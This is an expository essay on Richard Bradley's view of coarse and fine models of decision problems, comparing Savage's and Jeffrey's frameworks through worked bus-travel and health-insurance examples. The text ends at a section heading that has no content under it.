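# Richard Bradley on coarse and fine models of decision problems

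## Decision problems, partitions and Savage's small worlds

Decision theory is the study of choice, especially choice under uncertainty. Descriptive decision theory is about how people choose, while normative decision theory is about how they ought to choose, given what they believe and want. The leading normative theory is Bayesian. It represents an agent's beliefs by probabilities and her desires by numerical values, and its central rule is to pick the option with the highest average value, weighting each possible result by its probability. Richard Bradley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, wrote *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) for agents who cannot meet that theory's requirements.

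Bradley (2017) bases his project on two claims in the *Preface*. Bayesian theory is essentially right for an agent who is aware of all her options and can form a precise judgement about every relevant contingency, but people are often not in that position, and then the theory does not apply to them. In the *Introduction* (2017) he describes the idealised agent as "unbounded". Her beliefs, desires and preferences are consistent, she accepts every logical consequence of her beliefs, and she has a determinate attitude to every relevant prospect, or way the world might be. William Peden (2020), reviewing *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, notes that Bradley also gives up the idealisation of full awareness, which means having in mind every possible action, relevant state of the world and possible consequence. Full awareness may be desirable, but it is hard to see why rationality should require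 it, and having a precise opinion about everything does not seem to be an ideal at all.

None of this turns the book into psychology. In a 2015 draft of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley separates his aim from that of behavioural economics: he wants to prescribe how people with limited time and skill should decide, and leaves the description of their habits to others. His rules demand only consistency. They permit some patterns of believing, valuing and acting and rule out others, but they never dictate a particular belief or goal, and they leave the agent to describe her problem as she sees fit. (Not in any way whatever: Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, a set of replies to critics, repeats that he rejects an "anything goes" view of descriptions.)

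Peden thinks this permissiveness leaves the theory rather hollow, since an agent may hold almost any beliefs on almost any evidence and still satisfy it. The worry is fair when the question is what to believe, but it has less force against advice on how to describe a problem. If an agent's two descriptions of one choice favour opposite acts, she has a difficulty by her own standards, whatever her beliefs are.

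### The bus and the appointment

The book's first chapter, *Decision Problems*, begins with someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus to an appointment. If she walks, she will be a little late. If she takes the bus, she will be early in light traffic but very late in heavy traffic, perhaps enough to lose the appointment.

Bradley sets this out in vocabulary from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* first appeared in 1954. A state is a way the world may be that the agent does not control, and a consequence is what she gets. Savage (1972, revised edition) defines an act as a function that assigns one consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state count as the same act. The problem can then be written as a table.

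| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | Late, with the fare to pay | Early, with the fare to pay |
| Walk | Slightly late, at no cost | Slightly late, at no cost |

Two sets of numbers turn the table into a recommendation. The agent needs a credence in each state, that is, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a utility for each consequence, a number for how much she values it. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over the states, of credence times utility:

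E(act) = P(S₁) × U(C₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × U(Cₙ)

Here S₁ to Sₙ are the states and C₁ to Cₙ are the consequences of the act in those states. In *Decision Problems*, heavy traffic has a probability of 0.5. The bus has a utility of 3 in light traffic and 0 in heavy traffic, and walking has a utility of 1 in both. The expected utility of the bus is (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 3) = 1.5 and that of walking is 1, so she should take the bus. If her credence in heavy traffic were p, the bus would have an expected utility of 3 × (1 − p), and walking would have the higher expected utility if p were above two thirds.

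### Splitting and merging states

A partition is a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. "Heavy traffic" and "light traffic" form a partition if she counts every traffic condition as one or the other. "Heavy traffic" and "rain" do not, since both could be true, or neither.

A refinement splits one or more of the possibilities in a partition. She might divide heavy traffic into "slow" and "at a standstill", which gives her three states with light traffic as the third. Coarsening merges possibilities, as when she combines "slow" and "at a standstill" back into "heavy". Her credences of 0.3 for slow and 0.2 for standstill then add up to the old 0.5. The consequences are harder to combine, because the bus makes her late in slow traffic and makes her miss the appointment at a standstill, yet the coarse table has one cell for both, with one number in it. She could also refine by combining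 traffic with weather, which gives four states. Walking would then have two consequences, arriving dry and arriving wet, where the original table shows only one.

Savage makes the same point with eggs. A dozen eggs, each of which may be good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. A person who cares only about the one brown egg in the dozen needs only two. "The brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of her smaller world, but it covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the larger one. The smaller world leaves out distinctions between states, but each of the 4,096 still falls under one of her two. Savage allowed for dropping a state outright only where the person regards it as virtually impossible. Possibilities she has never thought of need different tools.

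Savage also used refinement to deal with doubts about consequences. In his best-known example, a man finishing an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth straight in, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The obvious states are that the sixth egg is good and that it is rotten. But he may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage replied that the man can simply use four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is good and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet.

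### Why Savage needs the whole world described

The omelet remedy leads to trouble if it is applied without limit, because another split is needed for every remaining doubt. *Decision Problems* traces the pressure to keep splitting to three conditions in Savage's theory. First, each state must determine what consequence each act would have. Second, the probabilities of the states must not depend on which act is chosen. Third, a consequence must be worth the same to the agent whichever state it comes about in and whichever act brings it about. Savage meets the third condition by making consequences maximally specific, so that they include everything the agent cares about. The states must then be just as specific, or they would leave undetermined some feature of a consequence that matters to her. He therefore defines a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed".

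Health insurance shows how much work it takes to describe consequences so that their value doesn't depend on the state. A simple table has good and poor health as its states and sums of money as its consequences, so it leaves out how illness can change the value of money to the buyer. A sick person may value money more, because she has to pay for things she used to do herself, or less, because she enjoys it less. Savage cannot accept the natural repair, which is to write her health into the consequence ("reduced income, in poor health"), because he counts every function from states to consequences as an act. Any consequence must therefore be able to occur in any state, and poor health cannot occur in a state of good health. The buyer must instead spell out whatever about illness changes the value of money to her, such as the help she can expect from family and friends, the services that government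 and charities provide, and her own frame of mind.

The states also pose a problem, because buying insurance may lead someone to take less care of her health and so change her odds of falling ill. To remove that influence, she would have to replace "good health" and "poor health" with combinations of the genetic, environmental and historical factors that lie between the purchase and her later health. Bradley adds that the repairs conflict, because a state more easily determines which consequence occurs when the consequences are vague, but only detailed consequences keep the same value from state to state.

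Savage saw that nobody could finish such a description. He imagined a man named Jones choosing whether to buy a sedan or a convertible, each for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The value of each option depends on events Jones can't be sure of, though all three look like sure things. The convertible is worth having only if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, either car would be a mistake if illness in the family caused a financial emergency, and high inflation would make almost any durable good better than cash. "The convertible" in Jones's table is therefore a gamble over everything that might happen to its owner. Savage concluded that a consequence in the strict sense is an idealisation that perhaps nothing real comes close to.

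In Savage's terms, the grand world is the decision problem described in every respect that matters to the agent. A small world is the same problem described with coarser states and consequences. Its states partition the grand world, so that each contains many fully detailed states. Each of its consequences is, in the grand world, an act whose outcome is still uncertain.

Savage contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to the limit, looking before leaping would mean choosing a single policy now for the rest of one's life, down to the smallest detail, while taking account of every unknown state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", since people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He still took it as the proper subject of his theory, because he held that crossing bridges when one comes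 to them amounts to confining attention to a world small enough that one can look before leaping in it. He could not say how to pick such a world, and thought it a matter of judgement and experience for which there were no sharp general principles.

Readers have interpreted these pages differently. Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, takes Savage to have restricted his theory to small worlds, and complains that modern Bayesians apply it everywhere. Bradley, in *Decision Problems*, describes a theory designed for grand-world problems, which Savage thought people could extend to small ones under certain conditions. Savage's text supports both readings. His argument is guided by an idealised person who makes a single decision in her whole life, how to live, but he expected people to apply the theory to small, isolated decisions. This is awkward, because the argument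 for maximising expected utility is clearest for the grand-world decision, and nobody can draw up the table for that decision.

Glenn Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, raised a different objection. Savage offered his postulates as standards of consistency, to be used much like logic, so evidence that people violate them seemed irrelevant. Shafer argued that such evidence does matter, because Savage's case for the postulates relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. Bradley is more conciliatory. He keeps Bayesian theory as the right account of unbounded agents and looks for further rules for bounded agents.

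Someone with only a small table needs to know when it recommends what the full one would. The bus example shows that the two can disagree. Suppose she had only slow traffic in mind when she assigned 0 to arriving late. She then splits heavy traffic into slow (credence 0.3) and standstill (0.2), and realises that losing the appointment would be worth −6 to her. The bus now comes to (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × −6) + (0.5 × 3) = 0.3, which is less than the 1 she gets by walking. The finer table therefore recommends walking where the coarse one recommended the bus, although only the detail of the description has changed.

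*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) defends a model of deliberation in which further reasoning can overturn earlier conclusions. It accepts that such reversals happen, proposes that agents enlarge their small worlds over time, and attributes to Savage the view that reversals are impossible. This attribution fits Savage's ideal, where everything left unsaid is already implicit in the decision table, but it is too strong for his book as a whole. Savage knew that a small world could satisfy all his postulates and still give its events the wrong probabilities. He felt that the danger of being misled by such a small world was remote, but admitted that his failure to find a usable test for one was "ground for caution".

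### Jeffrey's alternative

Bradley builds on a different version of Bayesian theory, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who supervised his doctoral work. In Jeffrey's theory belief and desire have the same objects: propositions, which Bradley calls prospects. Whether a prospect serves as a state or as a consequence depends on who is deciding. Rain is a state for a farmer, but it is a consequence for a shaman with a rain dance. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will, such as "I take the bus". Its desirability, Jeffrey's term for the value of a proposition to the agent, is an average over the ways it might turn out:

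Des(A) = P(S₁ given A) × Des(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ given A) × Des(A and Sₙ)

The insurance buyer can now keep her two health states. She values each combination of policy and health as a whole, so money may be worth more to her when she is ill. She may also consider illness more probable if she buys the policy than if she does not. A state also doesn't have to fix exactly what she gets. Bradley prefers Jeffrey's framework to Savage's mainly because it places these looser demands on how a decision problem is described.

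*Decision Problems* acknowledges a drawback of the framework, which is that exactly how to evaluate acts is controversial. The probability of a state given an act A can be high because A brings the state about or merely because A is a sign of it, and decision theorists disagree about whether being a sign should by itself count in favour of doing A.

Bradley also keeps Savage's acts. He adds conditionals to Jeffrey's propositions, so that taking the bus can be expressed as "if traffic is heavy I arrive late, and if it is light I arrive early". He reports that this lets him derive Savage's theory inside the extended framework. The philosopher Seamus Bradley points out in a review of *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that the value of such an act equals its expected desirability only when the agent's preferences meet certain conditions. What Savage required of every decision problem thus becomes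 a special case.

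## Choosing how much detail to include

Jeffrey's framework allows an agent to use a coarse table, but she still has to choose one. Savage left that choice to judgement and experience. Bradley offers somewhat more guidance in *Decision Problems*, where he claims that some descriptions of a decision problem are better than others, though many are permissible.

Permissible models of the same decision problem can differ in form. Bradley follows the philosopher John Broome in noting that an act can have results at different times, in different places and for different people, as well as in different states of the world. A cold beer is welcome in the evening but not first thing in the morning or during a philosophy lecture, so someone deciding whether to order one may do better with a table that has a column for each combination of time and place. When a table of states suits the problem, the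 decision maker can nearly always list more or fewer states.

For Bradley, one description of a decision problem is better than another if it helps the decision maker more, both in the quality of the decisions she is likely to make with it and in how efficiently she makes them. A description that is too sparse omits things the right choice depends on, while one that is too full takes more time and effort than the decision is worth. Someone who tried to list every feature of the world would never get to the choice. How much effort is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Bradley gives no formula for the balance, and it is hard to see how one would help, since working out the best amount of thinking also takes thought.

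### Two tests for including a feature

Bradley's advice about particular features is more definite. A feature is worth including if it is relevant and the agent can judge it. It is relevant if her choice is sensitive to the probabilities or utilities she might reasonably give it. Whether to take an umbrella depends on the probability of rain, but not on the probability of a dust storm on Mars. It also depends on how much she minds getting wet, but not on how much she minds getting hungry, because the umbrella doesn't affect her hunger.

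The bus example allows a more exact version of the test. In the coarse table, the bus has an expected value of 1.5 and walking has a value of 1, so each number can change somewhat before walking becomes the better choice. If h is the value of the bus in heavy traffic, the two acts tie when (0.5 × h) + (0.5 × 3) = 1, which gives h = −1. The limits for the other numbers can be found in the same way, by changing one number and holding the rest fixed.

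| Number in the table | Present value | Walking is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in heavy traffic | 0.5 | above 2/3 |
| Value of the bus in heavy traffic | 0 | below −1 |
| Value of the bus in light traffic | 3 | below 2 |
| Value of walking | 1 | above 1.5 |

She can leave out a football match in town if it could raise her credence in heavy traffic to 0.6 at most and would change nothing else. But she can't leave out the difference between slow traffic and a standstill. If her credences in these are 0.3 and 0.2, and the bus is worth 0 in slow traffic and −6 in a standstill, its average value in heavy traffic is −2.4, which is below the limit of −1. The direction of a change also matters. Rain makes walking worse, which only increases the bus's advantage, so she can ignore it unless it also slows the traffic.

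Each limit holds only if the other quantity stays fixed. A match that raised her credence in heavy traffic to 0.6 and lowered the value of the bus in heavy traffic to −0.5 would stay within both limits. But the expected value of the bus would then be (0.6 × −0.5) + (0.4 × 3) = 0.9, and she should walk. She may therefore have to consider several features together, even if none seems to matter on its own.

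Bradley also counts one feature as more relevant than another if the expected values of the acts are more sensitive to it. Taken literally, this test gives the wrong result for features that affect all the acts equally. A headache that lowered every cell by 2 would reduce the expected value of taking the bus to −0.5 and that of walking to −1. Both changes are large, but the bus would still be better. The test should instead measure how sensitive the difference between the acts' expected values is to each feature.

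The agent must also be able to judge the feature. Someone who has no idea whether it will rain, or who can't make sense of the forecast, gains little from a table with a column for rain. But the two tests can conflict, since rain may matter a great deal to a person who cannot judge it. If she drops the column, she has to put a single number on going without an umbrella, and her guess about the weather is hidden in that number. The limits reduce this problem because they show how precise a judgement has to be. The bus passenger only needs to be confident that heavy traffic is less than two thirds likely, rather than have a credence of exactly 0.5.

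People differ in what they care about and what they can judge, so the most useful description of a decision problem varies by person and occasion. Bradley concludes that a decision theory should be representation-tolerant, meaning that it should apply to whatever description of her problem the agent finds useful. Jeffrey's theory meets this standard better than Savage's. But a tolerant theory can still give different answers for different descriptions. Jeffrey's formula applies to both the coarse and the fine bus tables, but ranks a different act highest in each. *Decision Problems* also asks that the solution not depend on the description, which is reasonable only when the descriptions being compared include what matters.

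Jeffrey's theory may also be less tolerant about the level of detail than it seems. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, point out that its main mathematical foundation, a theorem by Ethan Bolker, requires every prospect to divide into finer ones without end. Savage's theory also needs infinitely many states, but other versions of expected utility theory need only a finite number. Bradley accepts that endless division fits poorly with a theory for bounded agents, especially if they must also have a preference between every two prospects. He gives this as part of his reason for developing a theory that allows incomplete preferences.

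### Judging relevance before the analysis

The sensitivity test seems to require some of the work that a coarse table should save. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2019), in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*, presents this as a dilemma. On one reading, a feature is relevant if the agent's judgements about the detailed description differ from her judgements about the simple one. She can then apply the test only if she already has the detailed judgements, so simplifying saves her nothing. On the other reading, a feature is relevant if her judgements would differ were she to make them. She can't discover that by reasoning from her current attitudes, yet Bradley holds, and Thoma grants for the sake of argument, that rationality never requires more than such reasoning can deliver.

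Thoma's own solution is that people start with views about which properties matter. A boat buyer may be unable to compare the boats on offer, but she knows she cares about price, longevity, performance and looks, and that the condition of the wood and the sail affects these. She can use that knowledge to decide what to include in her description before she evaluates any complete prospect.

This seems right as an account of how people begin. The bus example adds that the passenger needs only a rough upper bound on the football match's effect to dismiss it. Such a bound is much easier to find than a full table that includes the match. If she can't find even a rough bound, she will have to do part of the finer analysis and accept the extra work.

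None of this helps with a feature she never thinks of. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, the economist Peter Hammond (2026) uses the story of Odysseus and the Sirens. Sailors who had never heard of the Sirens saw a choice between a direct route that would get them home early and a detour that would get them home late. However they varied the values of "early" and "late", they would not have learned that the direct route led to their deaths.

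Thoma also argues from the need for rules about description that preferences are not the only attitudes that rationally constrain choice. Under Bradley's Choice Principle, an agent should choose whichever available option she most prefers, and Thoma takes him to hold that only preferences rationally constrain choice. Someone might believe that the weather matters to whether she should take an umbrella, and have beliefs about the weather, but leave it out of her description of the decision. Her preferences between the options as she describes them may be consistent, and she may act on them. Thoma argues that her choice is still irrational unless it happens to match what she would have chosen with the weather included.

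In his 2022 replies, Bradley agrees about the umbrella and denies that he ever held the view. The Choice Principle applies to the options as the agent conceives them, so it needs a supplementary account of how she should describe her problem. Under one rule in that account, she should include every contingency she considers more than marginally relevant. This is a rule of rationality because it concerns only how her own attitudes fit together. Taking account of everything that is in fact relevant is an ideal, but not a requirement of rationality.

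Thoma had considered a similar reply and found it inadequate. Her example is a person who finds nearly every property of one boat desirable and nearly every property of another undesirable, yet mistakenly judges the second boat better overall. Thoma thinks there is no sense in which this person ought to act on her mistake. Thoma proposes that "preference" should refer to what the agent's reasons support, whether or not the agent has worked it out. Bradley answers that such a person has already broken a requirement of rationality, because her preferences do not reflect her attitudes to the properties. On his view, the Choice Principle can stay as it is. The dispute makes little difference to advice on describing decisions, since on either view the person should go back over her reasons before she buys.

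The rule about contingencies matters more here, but it is weak. A person breaks it if she ignores rain that she thinks matters. It doesn't apply to the bus passenger who has never thought of a standstill, and someone who considers hardly anything relevant can satisfy it with a very short list. It may require too much of someone who considers many things relevant, unless the threshold for "marginal" rises with the effort of thinking.

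### Limits on redescribing consequences

Freedom to add detail creates the opposite danger, that someone will add whatever makes a choice look consistent. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but chooses mountaineering over staying at home. These preferences are circular. Maurice can defend them as consistent by distinguishing staying at home when the alternative is Rome from staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering, which would look cowardly. He may well see the options that way. But if anyone may draw any such distinction, the rule against circular preferences no longer excludes anything.

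Mongin and Baccelli criticise a similar move used to defend expected utility theory. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries, with prizes in millions of francs.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 for certain | 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of 100, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of 500, 90% chance of nothing |

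Allais thought it reasonable to take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. This combination violates expected utility theory, because in both choices the safer option is better exactly when 0.11 × U(100) is greater than 0.10 × U(500) + 0.01 × U(0). A defender of the theory can reply that winning nothing after turning down a certain 100 million also brings regret or disappointment. Winning nothing in the first choice is then a different consequence from winning nothing in the second, so the two preferences no longer contradict the theory.

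Mongin and Baccelli call this new description lazy. It removes the conflict but gives no reason to expect the choices that Allais had in mind. It also adds the bad feeling in only one place, although a person who wins 100 when she might have won 500 could be disappointed too, as could anyone who wins nothing in the second choice. Mongin and Baccelli would leave the consequences unchanged and include the feeling in how the agent evaluates them, as existing theories of regret do. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function, though he allows that they may be right about which approach is more practical.

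Bradley had not endorsed the redescriptions they attack, and he agrees that people should not redescribe consequences indiscriminately. He suggests that a new description should rest on a general claim about what matters to the agent, and that this claim should help predict and explain her choices in other situations. New states should mark things she is uncertain about and believes will affect the outcome, and new consequences should mark things she plausibly cares about. One claim that qualifies is that people care how well off they are compared with those around them. Bradley is undecided about regret, because it is hard to say how it depends on the way a person formulates her problem. He admits that the criteria are not very precise and that it may take time to find out whether a description meets them.

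Bradley himself uses redescription to resolve a problem from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds one red ball and two others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Ellsberg thought it reasonable to bet on red over black, but on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", and no single set of probabilities can justify both bets. Bradley resolves the conflict by including in each consequence the chance of winning as well as the money. Mongin and Baccelli would instead describe the consequences by the chances of drawing each colour, which brings the conflict back. Bradley objects that people care about the colours only because money depends on them. He adds that caring about chances also explains why people want fair procedures and why they value success at a task that was likely to fail. The Allais redescription had no such support from other cases.

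In *Framing it right?*, Mamou (2024) argues that the literature still has no satisfactory standard for a correct description. He proposes an instrumental standard, under which agents should describe a situation in whatever way serves the ends they care about, and so by the differences that matter to them. He objects to the effects of wording or framing when they lead someone to choose inconsistently across decision situations he calls "evaluatively equivalent". His proposal is close to Bradley's view that relevance depends on the agent, but it puts more emphasis on her ends and less on how sensitive the choice is to particular numbers.

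### Putting a value on the omitted detail

Hammond is more concerned with what should replace the detail an agent leaves out. He takes Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, and applies it to the choice of a model. The agent settles for a model that is detailed enough and then looks for the best option in it. Hammond's models are decision trees, diagrams in which acts and events branch off in the order they occur. When a branch is too complicated to follow, the agent cuts it and writes a number at the cut. This "subjective evaluation" is her estimate of the expected utility she would have found by analysing the branch in full.

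Chess players do this when they look a few moves ahead and judge the position they reach. Some chess programs have estimated a position's value by playing out many partly random continuations. A skilled player also picks out the lines most likely to change the result and studies them further before moving, which is Bradley's sensitivity test applied to branches. After each move, she can discard the branches that are no longer possible and use the effort she saves to study the rest.

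More analysis sometimes shows that the first decision tree was too small. Hammond describes an agency deciding whether to deepen a village well. It compares the cost of drilling and a stronger pump with the benefits of more water, then realises that the deeper well might lower the water table under neighbouring villages. It must now also decide whether to pay for a groundwater survey first.

Hammond's method lets an agent omit detail without treating it as worthless, but the result is only as good as the values she assigns where the tree is cut off. He accepts that an agent can maximise expected utility flawlessly within a truncated tree even when nothing justifies those values. The bus passenger's value of 0 for heavy traffic was unjustified in this way, because it overlooked the chance of a standstill.

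## Checking that the coarse model agrees with a finer one

The bus passenger's table failed because one value was wrong. A table can also have wrong credences and may still lead to the right act, so a sensible choice doesn't prove that the model behind it is sound. Health insurance is an example.

Savage's three conditions are demanding here. The buyer's state of health must determine what she gets with or without the policy, buying the policy must not change her chance of falling ill, and a sum of money must be worth the same to her whether she is ill or well. *Decision Problems* explains how the second and third conditions fail but gives no numbers, so the figures here are only illustrative. Her credence that she will fall ill is 0.1. After the premium, the policy leaves her 85 better off if she falls ill and 15 worse off if she stays well. Not buying counts as 0 in both states.

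| How she values money | Policy if ill (0.1) | Policy if well (0.9) | Expected value of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same in both states | 85 | −15 | −5 |
| Twice as much when ill | 170 | −15 | 3.5 |

She turns the policy down if she ignores the effect of health on the value of money, but buys it if she takes that effect into account. Describing the payout in more detail would make its value stable, but her health alone would then no longer determine what she gets.

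Moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, causes a different error. The table lists only the difference the policy makes in each state. That is enough if illness is equally likely whether or not she buys, because the harm of being ill then counts equally against both options. Suppose that, without insurance, being ill is worth −300 to her and being well is worth 0. Going without insurance has an expected value of 0.1 × −300 = −30. Buying has an expected value of (0.1 × −130) + (0.9 × −15) = −26.5, which is still 3.5 better. But if the policy made her careless enough to raise the probability of illness to 0.15, buying would have an expected value of (0.15 × −130) + (0.85 × −15) = −32.25, and she should not buy. Buying becomes the worse option once having the policy raises the probability of illness above about 0.13.

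### Right choices from wrong credences

Savage studied the relation between coarse and fine tables by giving Jones, his car buyer, a choice of lottery tickets. Each ticket may win nothing, a sedan, a convertible or a thousand dollars. A state of this small world says which prize goes with each ticket. The prizes are the small world's consequences, though in the grand world each is still an act with an uncertain result. (Savage admitted that a cash prize is really a chance to choose among many purchases. He let the best of them stand for the rest.)

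He called a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies all seven of his postulates. A person's choices in it then look like those of someone maximising expected utility. It is a true microcosm if, in addition, the probabilities and utilities behind those choices match the grand world's. The utilities turn out to match in every pseudo-microcosm, a result Savage found somewhat surprising. The probabilities may not. If h is a better prize than g, the probability that her choices imply for an event B is

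Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g given B) / E(h − g)

Here P(B) is her real credence in B, and E(h − g) is how much better she expects h to be than g. The amount she will stake on an event depends on both how likely she thinks it is and how much the prize would be worth to her if it happened, and Q combines the two.

For the insurance buyer, let h be one unit of money and g be nothing. The unit is worth 2 if she is ill and 1 if she is well, so its average worth is (0.1 × 2) + (0.9 × 1) = 1.1. Her implied probability of illness is therefore (0.1 × 2) / 1.1 = 2/11, or about 0.18. If she puts 2/11 into the simple table and counts money at the same rate in both states, buying comes to (2/11 × 85) + (9/11 × −15) = 35/11, or about 3.2, so she buys, as she would using the fine table. This value is the fine table's 3.5 divided by 1.1. The same division applies to every other choice that affects only her money,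 so the distorted table ranks all such choices correctly. Savage's postulates also require states that can be divided into very improbable ones, which she could supply by adding a long series of coin tosses to the table.

The error appears when she uses the number in a different decision. Suppose she is deciding whether to train a stand-in at work. Training costs 15, and having a stand-in is worth 100 if she falls ill. Her colleagues get the benefit, so its value to her doesn't depend on her health, and neither does the cost. With the true credence, the expected value of training is 10 − 15 = −5. With 2/11 it is about 18.2 − 15 = 3.2, so she wrongly goes ahead.

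Some bad small worlds are easier to spot. If the prizes were a skiing holiday and a home nurse, her ranking of them would depend on her health, which violates one of Savage's postulates. If illness doubled the value of large sums but not small ones, the odds implied by her bets could change with the size of the prize, which violates another. If illness doubled the value of all sums, her preferences would violate neither postulate.

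Savage found that a small world is a true microcosm exactly when the expected difference in value between any two consequences is the same given any small-world event as it is overall. The illness example fails this condition because the extra unit is worth 2 given illness but 1.1 overall. Savage doubted that anyone could verify the condition "without taking the grand world much too seriously". It holds automatically for consequences with the same value in every grand-world state, but those are the idealised consequences of the grand world. He was confident that it holds in cases like the draw of numbered tickets from a drum, since a car is worth the same to Jones whichever number comes up, but he couldn't say what justified this confidence in general. His example suggests that omitting a detail does least harm when the detail doesn't affect the value of what is at stake, and one's health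 usually does affect it.

### The averaging rule

Jeffrey's theory, in which the buyer can value policy and health together, contains a rule that ties coarse values to fine ones. Mongin and Baccelli give its basic form, for any two prospects F and G that cannot both be true:

Des(F or G) = [P(F) × Des(F) + P(G) × Des(G)] / [P(F) + P(G)]

The desirability of "F or G" is thus an average of the two desirabilities, weighted by probability. Now take any prospect X and a partition Y₁ to Yₙ. X is true exactly when one of "X and Y₁", "X and Y₂" and so on is true, and no two of these can be true together. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

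Des(X) = [P(X and Y₁) × Des(X and Y₁) + … + P(X and Yₙ) × Des(X and Yₙ)] / P(X)

Since P(X and Y₁) / P(X) is the probability of Y₁ given X, this becomes

Des(X) = P(Y₁ given X) × Des(X and Y₁) + … + P(Yₙ given X) × Des(X and Yₙ)

Jeffrey's formula for acts is the case where X is an act and the partition consists of states. If the states are independent of the act, P(Y₁ given X) equals P(Y₁). Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this to show that an act's expected utility in an adequate decision table equals its utility as a proposition.

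The coarse and fine tables agree because the rule applies twice. Under this rule, the value of taking the bus is an average over heavy and light traffic, and the value of taking the bus in heavy traffic is an average over slow traffic and a standstill. The probability of heavy traffic, times the probability of a standstill given heavy traffic, is the probability of a standstill. Substituting the second average into the first therefore gives the sum in the finer table. The same argument works for any further split, provided her attitudes obey the rule at every level.

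In the bus example, slow traffic has a credence of 0.3 and a standstill 0.2, so they make up 0.6 and 0.4 of the credence in heavy traffic. Suppose slow traffic makes the passenger about as late as walking would, so taking the bus in slow traffic is worth 1. The result then depends on how bad a standstill is.

| Value of the bus at a standstill | Average in heavy traffic | Value of taking the bus | Better act |
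|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Take the bus |
| −4 | −1 | 1 | Tie |
| −6.5 | −2 | 0.5 | Walk |

In the first row the finer values average 0, the number in the passenger's coarse table, so her choice stands. In the last row they average −2, so the 0 in the coarse table was wrong, and so was the decision to take the bus based on it. The mistake is in her coarse value, which should have been the average of her fine ones, and doesn't show that Jeffrey's theory contradicts itself.

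Mongin and Baccelli doubt that Jeffrey has solved Savage's problem. They think a real solution would keep states, consequences and acts distinct, whereas Jeffrey blurs them. That criticism seems too harsh for the insurance table, where the buyer can easily tell her health from her policy while valuing them together. Their point about credences is stronger, because Bolker's theorem, on which Jeffrey's theory rests, can represent the same preferences with more than one pair of probabilities and desirabilities, unless the desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. So the buyer's choices alone may not reveal her credences, just as they did not in Savage's pseudo-microcosm.

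The philosopher James Joyce closes this gap by starting from judgements about which prospects are more probable, as well as from preferences. Mongin and Baccelli object that this departs from the main tradition, which derives probabilities from preferences alone. Bradley uses Joyce's theorem in the book, but replies that a theorem he proved himself in 2007, for an enriched version of Jeffrey's theory, would also work. The insurance buyer shows why direct judgements of probability are useful. She would rather bet on falling ill than on winning a one-in-seven draw for the same prize, because 0.1 × 2 is more than 1/7 × 1.1, even though she would say that winning the draw is more likely if asked directly.

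### Agreement in causal decision theory

Jeffrey's rule weights each state by its probability given the act. Causal decision theory uses the probability the state would have if the agent performed the act, so an act's value doesn't rise or fall merely because the act is a sign of a state. Suppose the insurance buyer's probability of illness given that she buys is 0.15, only because people who already feel unwell are more likely to buy. Buying doesn't affect her health, so under causal decision theory the probability stays at 0.1 and buying is the better choice.

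Bradley says that Joyce has persuaded him of causal decision theory. In his 2022 replies he discusses Joyce's example of someone choosing between birdwatching and surfing, without knowing whether a friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. The value of birdwatching is the value of each combination, such as birdwatching with binoculars, weighted by its probability on the supposition that she goes birdwatching. The 2015 draft of Bradley's book has the general formula:

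V(A) = P_A(S₁) × U(A, S₁) + … + P_A(Sₙ) × U(A, Sₙ)

Here P_A(S₁) is the probability of state S₁ under act A, and U(A, S₁) is the utility of the consequence of A in that state. Jeffrey took P_A(S₁) to be the conditional probability of S₁ given A, but causal decision theorists disagree. If the states don't depend on the acts and the value of the consequences doesn't depend on the states, the formula reduces to Savage's.

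A coarse causal table matches a finer one only if each coarse cell averages the finer values using the same act-dependent probabilities. In the cell for taking the bus in heavy traffic, the weight on a standstill must be P_bus(standstill) / P_bus(heavy). If the passenger fills that cell with Jeffrey's desirability, the weight is instead the probability of a standstill given heavy traffic and her taking the bus, which may differ.

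Suppose damp air tends to make her want to take the bus, and also tends to bring slow traffic to a standstill. She knows this but hasn't checked the weather. Taking the bus is then evidence of a standstill but doesn't cause one. Suppose this evidence raises the weight on a standstill within heavy traffic from 0.4 to 0.6, and leaves the weight on heavy traffic at 0.5. The bus is worth 1 in slow traffic and −3 at a standstill. With the causal weights, the heavy-traffic cell is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × −3) = −0.6, and the bus is worth 1.2 overall. With the other weights, the cell is (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × −3) = −1.4, and the bus is worth 0.8 overall. She would walk if she used a coarse table built from the second cell, but take the bus if she used the fine causal table. The coarse table has only one number for heavy traffic, so she couldn't see the mistake in it.

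### People without fine-grained attitudes

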